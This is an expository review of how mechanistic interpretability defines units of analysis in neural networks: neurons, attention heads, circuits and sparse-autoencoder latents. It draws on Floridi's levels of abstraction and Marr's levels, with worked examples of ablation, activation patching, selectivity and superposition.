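# Levels of description in neural networks: how neurons, circuits and modules are defined, and what to measure at each

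## Levels, observables and the parts of a language model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit the training data. Nobody sets the weights by hand, so the engineers who train a network usually cannot explain how it arrives at a particular answer. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for these explanations in the network's internal representations and computations. Much of their recent work concerns language models, which predict how a given text continues.

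To explain a network, a researcher must first decide what to describe. One option is the list of weights, which in the largest models contains hundreds of billions of numbers. The weights determine every output, but someone reading them could answer almost none of the questions people would want to ask. A researcher who describes the network in terms of neurons, its small computing units, can ask which inputs make a given neuron respond. One who studies a circuit, a limited part of the computation that produces one behaviour, can ask which parts that behaviour needs. One who divides the whole network into a few modules can ask which abilities disappear when one module stops working.

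Researchers have tried most of these options without settling on one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes how research moved from single neurons to learned directions in the network's activity, and treats these approaches as compatible descriptions at different scales and in different forms. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) argue that studies often leave their basic units undefined, which makes results hard to compare. Some of this difficulty is avoidable because the architecture defines every part exactly.

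### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a table of weights called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The model then keeps one running vector for each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

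Each layer has two components, an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 such layers. After the last layer, another table of weights, the unembedding, turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token.

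An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and to every earlier one, uses these weights to mix what it extracts from them, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream. The original transformer paper instead stacks the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplies that vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut the matrix into blocks and show that the output equals a sum of contributions, one per head. The stacked form runs faster, but the sum is easier to interpret. There are therefore two correct ways to divide up the same operation, even though every number in it is available.

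The MLP works on one position at a time, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes in its account of the residual stream, whereas heads also draw on earlier positions. Inside the MLP sits a hidden layer, typically with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. *Weight Patching* (2026) writes the contribution of hidden neuron $j$ as

$$a_j \, W_{\text{down}}[j,:]$$

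Here $a_j$ is the neuron's hidden activation, a single number that changes with the input, and $W_{\text{down}}[j,:]$ is a row of weights, a fixed direction along which the neuron writes. The MLP's output vector is the sum of $a_j W_{\text{down}}[j,:]$ over all hidden neurons.

Papers use the word "neuron" inconsistently, which makes it easier to confuse the hidden activation with the output vector. *Weight Patching* reserves the word for the hidden units, while Mueller and colleagues also use it for the individual entries of an output vector, each of which mixes contributions from every hidden neuron. Another drawback of using these entries as units is that the residual stream has no privileged basis, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Rotating the stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. (They set aside layer normalisation, a rescaling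 step.) Nothing in the architecture therefore gives any single entry of the stream a meaning of its own. Hidden neurons are different because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, so a rotation at that point would change what the model computes.

### Floridi's definitions

After choosing which part of a model to study, a researcher still has to decide how to record it. The researcher can record a hidden activation as a number with many decimals, or record only whether the neuron fired. The philosopher Luciano Floridi developed a vocabulary for stating such choices, partly from ideas in computer science. In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, he builds it up from simple terms.

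Floridi starts with a typed variable, which is a name together with the set of values it may take, called its type. An observable is a typed variable plus a statement of which feature of the system it represents. In his example, Peter and Ann both use a variable $h$, with rational numbers as values, for a person's height. Peter measures height in feet and Ann in metres, so they share a typed variable but have different observables.

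A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty, unordered set of observables. Describing a traffic light in Rome may take only one observable, colour, with the type {red, amber, green}. This level leaves out the brightness of the lamp, the height of the pole and how long the current colour has been showing. In Oxford the type would need a fourth value, because red and amber light up together for part of the cycle.

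The types of the observables generally allow combinations of values that never occur. For example, if each of the four traffic lights at a crossing has its own colour variable, the types allow all four to be green at once, which never happens at a working crossing. Floridi therefore adds a behaviour, a condition on the observables that is true of exactly those combinations the system can show.

A gradient of abstractions consists of several levels, each with its behaviour, and a statement of how their observables relate. In a nested gradient, each level refines the one before. For example, an engineer building the traffic light might add a level below the three-colour one, whose single observable is wavelength, a positive real number. Its behaviour is that the wavelength lies in the red, amber or green band, and the relation assigns each colour its band. In a disjoint gradient, the levels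 share no observables and no relations connect them. Floridi's example is a household's telephone and plumbing.

A hidden neuron gives a nested gradient with the same structure. The fine level contains $a$, a real number that represents the neuron's hidden activation on the current token. The coarse level contains $f$, which has the type {fires, does not fire} and takes the value "fires" exactly when $a$ is above zero. Each value of $a$ therefore determines $f$, but values of $a$ as different as 0.1 and 7 both give "fires".

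At the coarse level, a system can look random when it isn't. Floridi illustrates this with a version of chess in which an observer sees only which column each piece stands on, so captures seem to happen at random. Similarly, two texts can make the same neurons fire but lead to different predictions, so a network would look partly random to someone who records only which neurons fire.

Floridi also requires the levels of a gradient to be consistent, meaning that every state the detailed description permits must correspond to some state the abstract description permits. Suppose a researcher claims at the abstract level that neurons A and B never fire on the same token. A detailed description that allows A an activation of 0.4 and B an activation of 1.2 on the same token contradicts this claim, so the researcher has to give up the claim, give up the detailed description, or move the threshold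 for firing.

Floridi calls the constraints between levels "in general quite weak" but later in the same paper describes this condition as remarkably strong. For neural networks it seems weak, since a coarse description that permits every combination of values satisfies it automatically. The condition also covers only which values occur together, and causal abstraction is needed to describe what would happen if someone changed one of them.

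### Levels as tools of description

Philosophers have often used "levels" to mean that reality itself comes in layers, each with its own kinds of thing. Floridi accepts recent criticism of that view and calls the view probably untenable. He keeps levels as a method because people have access to a system's organisation only through some choice of observables. Defending a level of analysis by saying that it matches the system's real organisation is therefore circular, since the claim about the organisation also came from a choice of observables.

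Researchers can still judge some levels better than others by how well the levels fit together, how fully they use the available data, and whether they provide the explanations and predictions someone needs. Floridi says he does not know whether finer and finer levels can approximate every complex system, and he names the mind and society as possible exceptions.

Interpretability research has its own version of the dispute. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object to what they call the assumption of the One True Decomposition, the idea that each network has a single natural division into parts, which the right method would reveal. Their example is feature splitting. When researchers train a second network to break activations into simpler pieces, the number and fineness of the pieces depend on settings the researchers choose. Williams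 and colleagues argue that this dependence, which many in the field regard as a defect to repair, is a defect only if there is one correct set of pieces. They add that a division useful for controlling outputs may be a poor one for detecting deception.

The argument shows that the assumption needs support, but not that it is false. Unlike a brain, a network is an artefact, and Floridi remarks that knowledge of an artefact's organisation may come from its specification. Engineers specified the layers and heads of a transformer, so nobody has to discover those. The specification does not cover what they learn in training, and whether some divisions of the learned computation hold up better than others is an empirical question.

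The computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen has argued that Floridi's definition is incomplete because a set of observables also needs an annotation specifying which perspective to take towards it. This annotation lies outside the formal definition of the level. A neuron shows why it might be useful. Two researchers can both record $f$, "fires" or "does not fire", with the same threshold on the same texts. One may treat the neuron as a detector and ask which inputs make it fire, while the other treats it as a cause and asks how its firing affects the output. Their observables are identical, but evidence that would prove one of them wrong need not count against the other.

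### Three senses of "level"

In writing about neural networks the word has at least three meanings, and papers slide between them.

Most commonly, "level" refers to the size of the part. A neuron is part of an MLP, which is part of a layer, which is part of a network. Williams and colleagues describe such levels as mechanisms nested inside mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a brain cell as one simple event, then explain how it works in terms of ion channels. They add that the smaller parts are no more real than the larger ones.

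Another sense of "level" comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level describes what function the system computes and why that function suits the task. The algorithmic level describes how inputs and outputs are represented and the procedure that turns inputs into outputs. The implementation level covers the physical realisation. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use a cash register as their example. At the computational level, it adds numbers. Its algorithm might use decimal digits, starting with the least significant and carrying when a sum reaches ten, while Roman numerals would need a different procedure. The physical implementation may be gears or silicon.

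They also give sample claims about a language model. A computational claim is that the model can complete sentences grammatically. An algorithmic claim is that it first locates the subject, then identifies whether the subject is singular or plural, then picks the matching verb. An implementation claim is that a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number. These levels constrain one another. For example, a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it cannot run an algorithm that needs more successive steps than those layers provide.

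Marr's scheme is hard to apply to a trained network. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, observe that without some method of interpretation the algorithmic level is trivial, because the representations are just the vectors and the algorithm is just the network's computation from input to output. That description fits every transformer, so it explains nothing about how any of them works. Earlier authors avoided this problem by applying Marr's levels to training. For a network that learns to play games, they treated the learning procedure as the algorithmic level and the choice of architecture and optimiser as part of the implementation. This is a reasonable way to describe how networks learn, but it doesn't explain what a particular network has learned.

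Level in Floridi's sense, the choice of observables, is independent of both size and Marr's level. A claim about one neuron and a claim about a block of forty layers can both concern implementation, so size does not determine Marr's level. A researcher studying the implementation of one neuron can still choose to record it as a real number or as on or off. Floridi thinks that Marr's scheme can be restated as a gradient of three levels of abstraction. But he objects that Marr did not separate how a system is organised from how someone chooses to explain it, and so left the commitment to a particular organisation unstated.

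### Basic measurements

To find out whether a part matters, researchers need a measure of the output and a way of changing the part. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct next token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. In a text where Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally doesn't affect the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure because it is close to linear in the residual stream, which is a sum, so each component adds its own amount to the logit difference. Probabilities are less linear, since the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

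The choice of measure can change a conclusion. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested which token positions matter when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, and scored the same interventions by both probability and logit difference. Their ratio for the relative effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With a different way of corrupting the input, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. Logit difference can also mislead, because an intervention that damages the model indiscriminately can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits too.

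The simplest way to change a part is ablation, which overwrites its activation. Zero ablation inserts zero, a value with no special meaning for most parts. Mean ablation inserts the part's average activation over many inputs. Resample ablation inserts the part's activation from a run on another input, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that this tends to keep the network closer to states that occur in normal use.

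Activation patching generalises this last idea. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer or head shows where patching changes the answer. The result depends on which prompt supplies the saved activations. If they came from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt, patching would identify the parts that track the language but not those that recall the fact.

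Patching can go in two directions, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that they are not symmetric. Noising puts activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, and tests whether a part is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts activations from the original prompt into a run on the altered one, and tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Suppose component C responds only if both A and B do. Noising A alone breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B is still in its altered state. If C needs only one of the two, noising A has no effect, because B still activates C, while denoising A is enough to restore the behaviour.

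Mueller and colleagues bring these methods under one formula, the indirect effect, which comes from the statistics of causation:

$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $m$ is the output measure, and $z$ is the part under study, which takes the value $z_1$ on that input without intervention. The notation $do(z = z_2)$ means the researcher sets $z$ to $z_2$ and runs the rest of the network from there. The kinds of ablation differ only in where $z_2$ comes from.

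In an invented example, a neuron has activation 4 on the Colosseum prompt. The logits are 8 for "Rome" and 3 for "Paris", so the logit difference is 5. Each unit of the neuron's activation adds 0.5 to that difference, and nothing else in the network reacts to the neuron. The neuron's average activation over many texts is 3, and its activation on the Louvre prompt is −2.

| Ablation | Value inserted | Logit difference afterwards | Indirect effect |
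|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Resample (Louvre) | −2 | 2 | 3 |

The same neuron on the same input has three indirect effects, one for each replacement value, and all three are correct. Mean ablation gives a small effect because this neuron is active on most texts, so replacing 4 with 3 removes only what is unusual about this prompt. Replacing the activation with the Louvre value measures the difference between two landmarks. These calculations assume that nothing else reacts, which is often false in a real network. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components compensated for about 70% of what an ablation had removed, so a measured effect can be much smaller than what the part normally contributes.

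For denoising, researchers often report a share. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), on small transformers that predict a property of equations from number theory, uses

$$\text{patch} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is a logit difference. A score of 0 means that the patch restored nothing and 1 that it restored everything. If the Louvre run of the invented model has a logit difference of −4, then inserting the Colosseum activation raises it by 3, to −1. The full gap is 9, so this neuron restores a third of it.

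In the same example, the coarser observable misses differences in activation that affect the output. With the threshold at zero, mean ablation leaves the neuron in the state "fires", so its coarse state does not change, but the output changes by 0.5. Setting the neuron to "does not fire" is also ambiguous, because values of 0 and −2 both satisfy it, with effects of 2 and 3 respectively.

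## Neurons and attention heads as units

A transformer's architecture divides it into hidden neurons and attention heads, so a researcher can study these parts without training anything else. Whether they are good units for an explanation depends on how the trained network uses them.

### Privileged bases

A set of coordinates is a privileged basis if something about the network sets it apart from any rotated version. In an MLP, the nonlinear function does this. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Rotating the inputs before the ReLU and rotating back afterwards can change what the layer computes. For example, if two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1), the ReLU returns (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1).

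In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the nonlinear function to a processor that operates on bytes. Programs tend to keep related information together in a byte because the hardware makes that convenient. Similarly, networks often align the properties they represent with single neurons, though Olah adds that many neurons do not fit this pattern.

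The architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis, but training may still favour some coordinates. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that similar response patterns recur along single coordinates of the stream in independently trained models. The effect is partial and weaker than in image networks. One untested explanation is that when a few MLP neurons supply most of a coordinate's input, the coordinate inherits their response patterns.

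The softmax plays a similar role for attention heads. Each head applies its own softmax to its own scores, so mixing the scores of two heads would change the result. Inside a GPT-2-style head, however, the coordinates are arbitrary, because the head compares positions by taking the dot product of two vectors, which stays the same if both rotate together. A whole head is therefore a reasonable candidate for a unit, but a single coordinate inside it isn't.

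### What to measure on a head

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the output of a head at position $d$ as

$$o_d = W_O \sum_s A_{ds} v_s, \qquad A_{ds} = \text{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_d \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The head computes a query $q_d$ from the stream at position $d$, and a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$ from the stream at each position $s \le d$. The query has length $d_h$, and the matrix $W_O$ turns the mixture of values into a vector for the stream.

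The weights $A_{ds}$ form the attention pattern, which shows where the head reads from but not how much it moves. Heads often put nearly all their attention on the token that marks the beginning of the text. In GPT-2 medium, the vector that the median head writes from this token is 19.4 times smaller than its average for other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that attending to this token effectively switches the head off. They also found a neuron in layer 4 that seems to control whether a head in layer 5 is switched off in this way. When they removed the neuron's positive activations from that head's input alone, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

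Multiplying a head's output by the unembedding gives the head's direct contribution to each logit, but misses anything the head writes for later layers to use. Ablation captures those effects too, but it also captures how the rest of the network reacts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* notes that later components compensate by different amounts on different inputs, and draws a parallel with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region of the bird's brain disrupts singing at once, but birds recover from a permanent lesion there.

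Induction heads are the best-known attention heads defined by a measurable pattern. They help a model continue sequences that have appeared before. If a text contains "Vera Molnar" and later "Vera" again, an induction head at the second "Vera" attends to "Molnar" and raises its logit. Olsson and colleagues defined these heads in 2022 by two properties, measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. The tokens are random so that the model cannot predict the continuation from its knowledge of language.

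Researchers can score the first property as the average attention weight on the correct token throughout the second copy. In a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.01, so a score of 0.8 would clearly indicate the property. The second property needs a separate test because a head could attend to the right token and write something unrelated.

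Elhage and colleagues had already worked out how induction heads can operate. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came before it. The induction head then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one. Ablating the earlier head therefore stops the induction head from working, although the earlier head doesn't show the induction pattern itself. The definition also covers only repeated sequences, and the same head may do something else on other text. For some behaviours a single head is too small a unit, because the attention computation is spread over several heads.

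### What to measure on a neuron

The simplest way to study a neuron is to list the inputs that activate it most. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) turned this into a measurement for an image network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Each unit is a filter that applies the same weights at every position in the image. They marked the image regions where a unit's activation was in the top 1% and compared these with the regions that contained a given object. Their score is the area in both sets of regions divided by the area in at least one.

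One unit matched airplanes, although "airplane" was not among the training labels. Its overlap with airplanes was only 9.0%, but a threshold on its peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in a different dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy. However, the top 1% of a unit's activations are a poor guide to the other 99%, since the unit may respond moderately to something quite different.

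Selectivity compares a unit's responses to different classes of input. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, define it as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds only to dogs scores 1. A unit that carries a little information about every class scores low, so low selectivity doesn't mean that a unit is uninformative.

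Another approach is to describe in words when a neuron activates, and then score the description by how well it predicts the activations. Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests, each of which labels every token yes or no, for example according to whether it contains a digit. Their score is the share of the variance in activation that the label explains:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

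Here $v$ is the activation, $y$ is the label and $\beta$ is the share of tokens labelled yes. Suppose 10% of tokens contain a digit, and the neuron averages 5 on those and 0 on the rest, with a variance of 1 within each group. The total variance is 3.25, so the description scores 1 − 1/3.25, or 0.69.

Researchers can also have a language model write the description after reading the texts that activate the neuron most. A model then predicts the neuron's activations on new texts from the description alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This scoring also works for other units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any function that turns an input into a single number, which includes directions in activation space but excludes whole attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues cite a finding by Bills and colleagues that larger models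 have fewer neurons with good descriptions of this kind.

A description can predict a neuron's activations well and still mislead about its effect. In the last layers of GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found suppression neurons, which lower the logits of a group of related tokens. These neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the group. If a neuron suppresses years, someone who looked only at its activations might call it a year neuron and expect it to make years more likely. Multiplying its output weights by the unembedding matrix shows that it makes them less likely.

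That calculation can also miss a neuron's effect. One neuron in the final layer had unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Gurnee and colleagues set its activation to high values and found that it acts through the last layer normalisation. A large activation makes the residual stream vector longer, so the normalisation divides it by a larger number. The logits then move closer together and the model's prediction becomes less certain, while the ranking of the tokens hardly changes. They also saw cases where raising the activation made the prediction more certain, so this account is incomplete.

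### Selectivity and importance

Morcos and colleagues tested whether more selective units matter more by ablating units one at a time in three image networks. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network that classifies small photographs it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In the third, larger network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, though they cautioned that they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for other properties of an image.

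Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that a unit's apparent importance depends on how one measures the damage from removing it. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that classifies places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Across the units of a layer, selectivity predicted the largest drop in any single class much better than it predicted the overall drop. The largest of 365 drops will partly reflect noise, but noise would not explain why the classes whose accuracy fell most matched what the unit responds to.

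Bau and colleagues extended this to groups of units. They first measured how much removing each of the 512 units in their network's last convolutional layer reduced its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes. They then removed the units with the largest effects together.

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
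| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The experiment shows that a few units can account for most of the layer's contribution to recognising one class, and that these units respond to things that make sense for that class. It doesn't show that selective units are generally important, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect rather than their selectivity.

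Removing units one at a time can also hide the importance of units that do the same job. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which removing single units showed no benefit from selectivity, but removing many together suggested a mild benefit. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) removed units cumulatively within each layer and found that selectivity was generally associated with importance. It advises against comparing selectivity across layers.

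*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a further limit of ablation. Removing a selective unit from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with an extra term in the objective that discouraged or encouraged selectivity. They found that selectivity was neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for good performance. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), however, suppressing selectivity during the first passes through the training data impaired learning.

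Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, compared selective units with the human brain. They searched 35 trained image networks for units that respond more to faces, bodies or scenes than to anything else. They point out that a unit that responds only to faces and one that responds slightly more to faces than to everything else can both pass this test. Which units passed also depended heavily on the set of test images. Removing the selective units hardly affected how well the rest of the layer predicted responses in the corresponding human brain regions, and the selective units alone predicted those responses much worse.

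*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, which shares an author with this study, cites it as evidence that selectivity poorly predicts task importance. But Dipani and Ratan Murty tested importance for predicting brain responses, not for the networks' own tasks. The older experiments are still the best guide to importance on those tasks. They show that a unit's selectivity predicts little about its effect on overall accuracy but considerably more about its effect on particular classes.

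### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

All these measurements are harder to interpret when a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated properties. If a neuron responds to both cars and cats, but more strongly to cars, a list of its top inputs may contain only cars, even though ablating it affects how the network processes both.

One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties, or features, than it has dimensions. Take a network with two dimensions and three features. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

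$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The network stores a set of active features by adding their arrows. It reads a feature out by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's arrow. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the other two is −0.5.

| Active features | Stored vector | Readout for $f_1, f_2, f_3$ | After a ReLU |
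|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it. With two, the right features are still read out, but at half strength. Doubling every readout would correct this case, but a single active feature would then read as 2 instead of 1. With all three active, the arrows cancel and every readout is 0.

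The scheme therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active on about 1% of the inputs with any active feature. If each is active on half of all inputs, the share is 57%.

Both coordinates are polysemantic when treated as units. The first is 1 for $f_1$ and −0.5 for both $f_2$ and $f_3$, and the second is positive for $f_2$ and negative for $f_3$. Choosing different axes wouldn't help, because two perpendicular axes cannot line up with three feature directions. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition, because a network with enough dimensions for every feature could still store its features at an angle to its neurons.

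### Neurons that recur across training runs

If a neuron represents something the task requires, a network retrained from different random weights might learn a similar neuron. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most over 100 million tokens, and averaged these correlations. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure after applying a random transformation, roughly a rotation, to each layer of the other models. Without a privileged basis, the two averages should be about the same. They called a neuron universal if its average exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

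By this criterion, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Many universal neurons had simple descriptions. Some activated on one particular word, others depended on the previous token or on the position in the text, and 18 of the 26 letters had a neuron that activated most on that letter. Universal neurons tended to be inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few, as expected of neurons that represent a single property. Many also had near duplicates in the same model.

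Gurnee and colleagues take the low share of neurons with counterparts in other models as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most behaviours. This evidence is indirect, since a neuron without a counterpart may still have a specific function in its own model. Two models could represent the same property but divide it among their neurons differently.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000. They compared models in pairs instead of averaging over several, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The threshold affects the share more than training time does. At 300,000 steps, the share is 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6. More than 80%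 of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint.

They also report that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. This would mean that GPT-2 small barely needs about 94% of its MLP neurons, a result surprising enough to need independent replication.

The case for neurons as units has strengthened somewhat since researchers turned to learned features. Circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from learned features, and some learned features are close to neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP using many units, only a few of which are active at once. For one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, 11% of a transcoder's features read from the residual stream in a direction similar to a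 neuron's when training started from random directions, compared with 92% when it started from the neurons' own directions. In some training setups, the features that did not match a neuron had barely moved from their random starting points. The number of features that resemble neurons therefore depends partly on how training begins, so a low count is weak evidence that neurons are the wrong unit.

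## Learned features and subspaces as units

Researchers turned from neurons to directions because a network in superposition can have a separate direction for each feature but not a separate neuron. They relied on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) breaks into two claims: each feature lies along a single line in activation space, and each activation vector is the sum of a few active features. The architecture doesn't specify these directions, so researchers train a second network to find them.

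### How a sparse autoencoder works

The second network is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes activation vectors from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. It turns each vector into a list of numbers that are mostly zero, then rebuilds the vector from that list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as

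$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into the sparse code $f$, and the decoder turns $f$ into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The function $\sigma$ sets many entries of $f$ to zero and allows no negative ones. Each entry corresponds to one latent. A latent's encoder weights determine when it is active, and its decoder weights are the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Many papers call latents "features", but it is an open question whether a latent matches a feature of the model, so separate terms are useful.

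Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Ideally $S$ would count the active latents, but a count provides no gradient for training. Early SAEs therefore used the sum of the latents' activations (the L1 penalty), which also shrinks activations needed for accurate reconstruction. TopK SAEs instead keep the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and set anything below it to zero.

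Researchers must also choose the dictionary size (the number of latents), and the loss does not determine which size is right. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions.

Transcoders have the same architecture as SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. Their latents therefore describe what the MLP computes, and researchers have used transcoders to simplify circuit analysis.

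### What to measure

| Observable | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active latents (L0) | How many latents the SAE uses per token, on average | Whether each latent corresponds to a single property |
| Explained variance | How much of the variation in activations the SAE reconstructs | Small variations that strongly affect the output |
| Change in next-token loss | How much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation | Damage to rare behaviours, and whether individual latents are meaningful |
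| Reappearance across seeds | How often a similar latent turns up when training starts from other random weights | Whether the latent is important or easy to interpret |

Papers often report the change in next-token loss as the share of loss recovered, which depends on the baseline. The smallest SAE that Leask and colleagues trained recovers 91.5% of the loss compared with zero ablation, but 87.6% compared with mean ablation.

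For reappearance, researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained many SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if some latent there had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. These are some of their results for layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents:

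| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
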